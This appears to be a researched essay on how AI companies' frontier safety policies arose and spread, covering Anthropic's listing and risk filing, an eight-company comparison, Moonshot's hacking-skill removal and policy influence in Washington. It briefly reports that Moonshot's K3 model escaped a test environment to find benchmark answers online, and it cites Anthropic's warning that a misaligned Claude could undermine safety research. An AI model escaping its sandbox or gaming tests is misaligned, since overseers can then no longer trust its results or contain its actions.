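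Anthropic's donation of 5% of its shares is large but loosely defined. It would be worth $50 billion if the company were valued at $1 trillion. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the gift needs stockholders' approval and lists softening AI's effects on workers as one possible use of the money. Anthropic wholly owns the fund that receives the shares, so it hasn't given them to anyone independent.

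Both lists can be accurate because they mostly cover different things. Nearly everything Amodei listed either limits who can use Claude and for what, or supports industry-wide rules. Calvin's first five items are about how fast Anthropic builds the next model. Even the Mythos delay held back only a release and not the research behind it.

### A public company

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day, though its value later fell towards $1 trillion. It had grown from seven founders to more than 5,000 employees. Five people, including former employees and others close to the company, told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Five sources are too few to show how widespread this worry is.

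Anthropic warned investors about the dangers of AI more openly than companies usually do. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages describe risks, among them "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Anthropic told investors that criminals had already used AI for major cyberattacks, and that misuse in biology could do even greater harm. It added that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

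It also described a danger inside the company. Claude writes much of Anthropic's code and does a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a model with bad goals could undermine the work meant to detect those goals. Anthropic warned that its ability to measure whether its models behave as intended "may decline".

Risk warnings also protect a company from shareholders who might sue it later, so they are weak evidence of conviction. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down the danger. He found only brief mentions of existential risk, and took the filing to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also believed Anthropic's core business plan was recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, and noted the company's claim that it would lose to its rivals without this. If he is right, Anthropic's business depends on an ability that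 its safety policy treats as grounds for a delay.

Anthropic would find a pause harder to afford now than in 2023. Mowshowitz calculated that the company had $131 billion in hand, enough to last through a long delay. But its roughly $800 billion in commitments for computing power make sense only if it keeps growing.

On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, spoke to the crowd. Coxon had resigned in September over safety, warning that Anthropic was reckless to continue developing advanced AI. One resignation in a company of 5,000 is little evidence of wider staff opinion, but Coxon's complaint was about the speed of development, where Anthropic had departed from its founders' programme.

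Nolan reported that some prominent figures in the wider safety community who had once been sympathetic to Anthropic now saw it as a threat. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and now helps to run a standards organisation, said that many researchers he knew considered it "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler was giving his impression of his own circle. A spokesperson for Anthropic answered that the company remained true to its vision and still wanted AI companies to compete on safety.

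### Why the filters outlasted the pause

Anthropic's argument for dropping the pause applies just as well to its biological filters. If a competitor's unfiltered model gives a terrorist the same help, then filtering Claude prevents very little and puts only Anthropic at a disadvantage. Yet Anthropic promised to keep the filters whatever other companies do, so the collective-action problem can't fully explain which promises it kept.

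The difference in cost between a filter and a pause explains more. Anthropic wrote that it had been able to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place on its own and "at reasonable costs". A filter inconveniences a small number of customers, while a pause affects every customer, investor and employee who holds shares. A filter also directly reduces the risk of an attack planned with Claude, which would hurt Anthropic far more than one planned with a competitor's model.

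The filters were easier to keep because they already existed. Somebody's job was to improve them, and removing them would have been a visible step backwards. Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 lowered none of Anthropic's existing protections. It weakened only promises about protections that Anthropic had yet to build.

A priority can also survive without a written rule, as hacking did at Anthropic. The company's first policy required experts to test a dangerous model for hacking before release. By early 2026 the policy no longer treated hacking as a formal category of risk and listed it only as an ability to keep assessing. That February Anthropic removed even this. Williams and Freund guessed that Anthropic no longer expected hacking to cause a catastrophe on the scale the policy covers. Less than two months later, Anthropic was holding back Mythos because of its hacking skills,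 and in November it delayed another model for the same reason. Hacking got management's attention without a formal threshold because it had become an immediate danger to Anthropic's own customers, which is not true of dangers that are still hypothetical.

Biology may soon be a harder test. Anthropic's current policy has a second biological threshold, for models that could replace the few hundred specialists able to help a well-funded team design a new weapon at least as deadly as COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt safeguards that could stop even well-resourced attackers, probably including security against theft by most state hackers. It promises that its own protections will be at least as strong as its current ones and cover more kinds of request, and that it will advise policymakers on how to detect such threats.

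## Would AI companies have adopted these priorities anyway?

Anthropic and OpenAI are no longer unusual in testing their models for biological weapons and hacking risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frontier safety policies that twelve companies had published by December 2025. According to its summary, eleven named biological weapons and eleven named some form of cyberattack. Several of these companies have no known link to effective altruism. They either took the priorities from companies with such links or had reasons of their own.

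### Eight companies compared

The table applies only the first of the four tests for a carrier, which is whether the person held the belief before taking the job. The hazards come mostly from METR's comparison.

| Company | People with earlier existential-risk views | First frontier safety policy | Hazards named | Promise to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, later Holden Karnofsky | September 2023 | CBRN weapons, AI research, hacking (until February 2026) | Must delay in only two situations |
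| OpenAI | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Miles Brundage | December 2023 | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Halts development at the critical level until it has specified safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Shane Legg, Allan Dafoe | May 2024 | CBRN weapons, hacking, manipulation, AI research, misaligned models | Continues only if it judges the risk acceptable |
| Meta | None known | February 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking, later loss of control | First policy: stops development at the critical level if safeguards fail |
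| Microsoft | None known | February 2025 | CBRN weapons, hacking, advanced autonomy | Pauses development and release if it can't reduce a risk enough |
| Amazon | None known | February 2025 | CBRN weapons, hacking, automated AI research | Release only |
| xAI | Elon Musk | February 2025, as a draft | CBRN and cyber weapons, loss of control | Release only, tied to test scores |
| Moonshot | None known | None by December 2025 | Hacking, in one 2026 release | None known |

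"None known" is a weak entry. These companies employ thousands of people, most of whom have never published their views on extinction.

Altman is in the table because of a blog post he wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI launched. In it, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He said an engineered virus was a more likely disaster, but would probably leave some people alive. So Altman, whom OpenAI's safety staff later opposed, had started with much the same fears as they had.

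A leader's fear of extinction does not decide how strict a company's rules are. Musk had warned about AI for years before he founded xAI, yet METR found no conditions for halting development in xAI's policy, while Microsoft promises to pause. Microsoft's written promise is now broader than Anthropic's, but it was also easier to make, because Microsoft relied heavily on OpenAI's models at the time and had less frontier training of its own to pause.

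Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses, is a better comparison than any company in the table. It signed the same international commitments as most of them, but its policy lists malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, and omits biological weapons. A company might well produce this list by asking what could go wrong for its customers. Cohere's models were also less capable than the leaders', so it had less reason to worry about biology, but its policy still shows that AI companies did not automatically make biology a priority.

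### Google DeepMind had believers and a parent company

Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010. In a 2011 interview with the blogger Alexander Kruel, he ranked AI as his number one risk for the century and an engineered pathogen as a close second, though he said he knew little about pathogens. No company published a frontier safety policy until 2023.

Yet DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, did not publish its Frontier Safety Framework until 17 May 2024, according to the company's page about it. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their own frameworks, and governments and companies were about to meet in Seoul to discuss AI safety. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the current version, counts DeepMind as the third frontier company to adopt such a framework. A co-founder's early fears therefore can't explain the timing by themselves.

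DeepMind did have people ready to write such a policy. It had hired Allan Dafoe, who led AI governance research at Oxford, and ten of its employees had co-written the May 2023 paper on testing for extreme risks. Dafoe and two others signed the announcement of DeepMind's framework. The hazards in the Google DeepMind (2024) version were autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, all of which the 2023 paper had covered in some form.

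The rules give DeepMind a lot of discretion. Under the third version, from September 2025, the company can accept a risk if its safeguards have reduced the danger enough. For security against theft, it can also accept a model if the model is as well protected as others with similar abilities, or if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. According to the critique of version 3.1, the framework had improved in several ways, but its governance section was thin and it still relied on the company's own judgement.

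Without Dafoe and his colleagues, Google would have had to find other people to write its policy. Microsoft and Amazon found people to write theirs, but they did so nine months later, when they had more examples to draw on.

### Meta, Microsoft and Amazon met a deadline

METR could compare only three frontier safety policies in August 2024. By March 2025 there were twelve, according to an earlier edition of its comparison, METR (2025). Sixteen companies had promised at the Seoul summit to publish such a policy before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first policies that month, and xAI published a draft. The shared deadline is a much more likely explanation for this timing than a sudden change of belief at all four companies.

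Meta is the most interesting of them because it wrote rules on biological weapons and hacking even though its chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, had publicly ridiculed the idea that AI might wipe out humanity. It started with outcomes it considered catastrophic and worked backwards to the steps an attacker would have to take, such as guiding a small, low-skilled group through complicated laboratory protocols. Meta promised to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and it couldn't reduce the risk.

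To reach that threshold, a model has to "uniquely enable" one of the attacks, which is a demanding standard. If a competitor's model already gives the same help, Meta could argue that its own model does not uniquely enable the attack.

Meta's first policy did not cover loss of control. Its successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, does, in a section Meta described as new. Between the two policies, Meta rebuilt its AI organisation and hired Alexandr Wang and some of the safety and evaluation staff from Wang's company, Scale AI, according to *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026). The new staff may have brought the subject with them. Meta may also have added it because laws had begun to mention it, or because its models had become better at acting alone.

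The other policies follow a similar pattern. In METR's summary, Meta, G42, Cohere and NVIDIA named neither loss of control nor automated AI research as a hazard, although all except Cohere named biology. Loss of control, the fear most specific to the existential-risk community, spread less widely than threats already familiar to the military and police.

### xAI took its tests from outsiders

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organised a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He has also advised xAI since 2023. He doesn't meet the second test for a carrier, power over policy, because an adviser can propose a rule but can't stop a release. His influence on xAI is better treated as outside pressure, like METR's on Anthropic.

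His nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, has influenced how xAI tests its models. With Scale AI, it developed MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure, and xAI will not release a model unless it lies less than half the time on that test. For biology and chemistry, xAI developed its questions with SecureBio, the Open Philanthropy grantee behind the Virology Capabilities Test. The model must answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted questions.

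These limits are clear but not strict. A model that lied 49% of the time would meet the first. If a model answered 5% of restricted questions and its answers were independent, someone who asked 20 of them would get at least one answer about 64% of the time. xAI's example still shows that a company can get its biological tests from the existential-risk network without giving anyone from that network control over a release.

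### Moonshot removed hacking from the lessons

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish for anyone to download and modify. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) explained how Moonshot had reduced the model's hacking skills. The company had noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as the later stages of training expanded. It traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, so it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

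Moonshot then compared the released model, trained with the removal, to a version trained without it. Each got the source code of real software such as the Linux kernel, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run the attacker's code. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, and the version without the removal solved 90.5%. Their predecessor, K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

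The removal did change the ranking, however. DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7% on the same test. Without the removal, Moonshot would have published a stronger hacking model than DeepSeek's instead of a weaker one.

That matches the reason Moonshot gave. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot also argued that open models help defenders check old software that nobody else reviews, and that such abilities should spread gradually. These arguments are about computer security, and people can accept them without believing in a risk of extinction.

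Moonshot had other reasons to be careful. In July the White House had accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips. In August K3 had drawn scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, and TechInformed reported that the model had completed a simulated attack on a network. A week before the release, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws. The proposal was a draft, but a company that publishes its weights worldwide would have to take it seriously.

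Other Chinese developers had already made general promises. In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, agreeing to study risks such as bias, discrimination and uncontrollable behaviour in new kinds of AI, including agents and robots. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found these domestic commitments strongly similar to the international ones. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab went further in 2025 by publishing a detailed risk framework with Concordia AI, a safety consultancy.

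Some companies made safety commitments but didn't follow them with policies. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that no Chinese company had fulfilled the commitments it signed in the Seoul process. But the failure wasn't limited to China, since METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists no policy for Mistral in France or Inflection in the United States.

### Governments and better models

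In the White House commitments of July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to test for several dangers, including help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, and models that copy themselves. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had therefore committed to testing for biological and hacking risks two months before Anthropic published its first scaling policy.

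The Seoul commitments of May 2024 gave companies a structure for their safety policies. Companies agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, to explain how they would stay below them, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't. They could choose which risks to cover, and most chose biology and hacking, which suggests that they were following the earlier list, each other's policies or their own test results.

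Government influence can explain why companies published safety policies, but not how seriously they took them. Amazon and xAI signed the commitments in Seoul, but their policies contain no conditions for halting development. The Future of Life Institute reviewed the same commitments in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) and could not tell how far some companies had put their published policies into practice.

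The other rival explanation is that models became dangerous and companies noticed. This fits hacking well, since Moonshot restricted a skill it had measured, and Anthropic did the same when it held back Mythos. It fits biology less well, because the early rules came before the ability did. Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote biological thresholds before OpenAI's trial with GPT-4, which found little uplift, so somebody had to care about the danger while it was still mostly a forecast.

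By 2025 that had changed. METR cites OpenAI's judgement that a version of its deep research system without safeguards was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. A company that started writing its policy then could have made biology a priority based on test results alone, if it ran the tests.

These explanations are hard to separate because each one influenced the others. Amodei used results from Anthropic's own tests to tell senators about biological risk four days after the White House announced its commitments. Governments asked companies for rules partly because companies had told them what the models might do. A manager at Microsoft who wrote a biological threshold in 2025 could have been responding to a government's request, a competitor's policy and a test result at once. We also can't treat governments as entirely independent of the existential-risk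 community, because it had been funding advisers to them.

### Open Philanthropy's people in Washington

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022 with nearly $3 million. Three senators who worked on AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to license AI companies, had one who came straight from OpenAI.

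Larger sums went to institutions. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) received $55 million before its 2019 launch and $42 million in 2021. In spring 2023, RAND received $5.5 million for AI risks and $10 million for biosecurity. Its head, Jason Matheny, had discretion over how to spend the money, and he soon became an Anthropic trustee. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, sat on Anthropic's board.

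Politico also obtained an email from Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, with a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. Alstott wrote that about 40 congressional staffers had seen it, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. That September he testified to a Senate panel about existential risks from AI, especially in biosecurity. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

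Deborah Raji of Berkeley and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University feared that Congress would spend its limited attention on speculative dangers and neglect bias, misinformation and privacy. Ethics specialists objected to a funder with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic paying people who might write the rules for both companies. Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight, called this arrangement a conflict of interest.

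Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, replied that the organisation took no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that it funded many people who didn't share its fears. He argued that licensing would burden rich companies most, because smaller developers would not build systems dangerous enough to need a licence. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, said Horizon did not screen applicants for their beliefs or direct them to particular offices. Both pointed out that other organisations fund similar fellowships. RAND and CSET said that donors did not control their conclusions. Dustin Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic shares back into philanthropy.

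An August 2022 Open Philanthropy document weakens the claim about screening. In it, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that it also valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

Fortune (2023), summarising the investigation, called the influence covert. That description fits Alstott's email but not the fellowships, since Politico found many of the placements listed on Horizon's own website. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, described similar growth in well-funded groups, most of them linked to effective altruism.

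Politico showed that these people had access, and Romney's reaction suggests that some of them persuaded their audience. It did not show that a fellow changed a law, and Congress has not passed the licensing plan. Its evidence about the fellows also concerns Congress and federal departments, not the drafting of the White House commitments. Politico made a bigger claim about Britain, which set up the series of summits that continued in Seoul. It said researchers affiliated with effective altruism largely dominated the British government's work on advanced AI. If that is even partly right, the companies that wrote policies because of Seoul were partly responding to people with the same fears as Anthropic's founders.

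Governments would probably have raised biological and cyber risks even without the people worried about existential risk. States had banned biological weapons by treaty in the 1970s and had been defending their networks for decades, so an official asked to list the worst uses of a new technology would likely have thought of both without grant funding.

### Did the later companies copy?

The notes to the third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* link to Anthropic's scaling policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, METR and a British government paper on safety processes. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the current version as informed by the broader discussion of such frameworks.

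Microsoft's wording is even closer to that of an earlier policy, OpenAI's first framework. Microsoft uses the same four levels and defines them for CBRN weapons in almost the same way.

| Level | OpenAI, December 2023 | Microsoft, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Helps experts create a known threat | Gives an expert some help with a known threat |
| High | Helps people with basic training create a threat, or helps an expert develop a new one | Gives people with a science education meaningful help with a known threat, or an expert with a new one |
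| Critical | Helps anyone create a known threat, helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or does all the engineering itself | Makes a known threat much easier for low-skilled people, or helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one |

Microsoft also promises to keep a model's risk at medium or lower after safeguards, which was OpenAI's rule until April 2025. The two companies were close partners, so Microsoft hardly needed people worried about existential risk on its own staff to bring in these priorities.

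Other borrowings are smaller. Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" resemble DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". Magic, a coding company, tracks "autonomous replication and adaptation", the danger that ARC Evals specialised in. METR made copying even easier by using its page *Published company policies* to provide example drafts and offer help to companies considering a policy.

It is harder to say that the later companies copied carriers. Paul Christiano's if-then structure came from the existential-risk community, but Aleksander Madry and David Robinson, who worked on the OpenAI framework that Microsoft followed, don't fit the definition of a carrier well. OpenAI also borrowed from a later company, taking criteria for the 2025 revision of its framework from Meta. After two or three rounds of borrowing, a company could adopt a rule without knowing or caring whose fears had first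 led to it.

Hacking would almost certainly have become a priority without people worried about existential risk. Software companies already employed people to work on it, and the models' own hacking performance made it impossible to ignore. Biology would probably have followed once governments asked about it, but later, perhaps only after a trial alarmed a company. A written threshold tied in advance to a promise to stop is the part least likely to have appeared anyway. No company in this comparison published one before Christiano and ARC Evals worked out the idea, and the companies that did so afterwards could read their text or documents based on it.

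Copying has since become partly compulsory. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, test against them and respond. These developers must now document much of what Anthropic once published voluntarily, even if none of their staff worry about extinction. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable levels of risk and to proceed only if the risk is acceptable.
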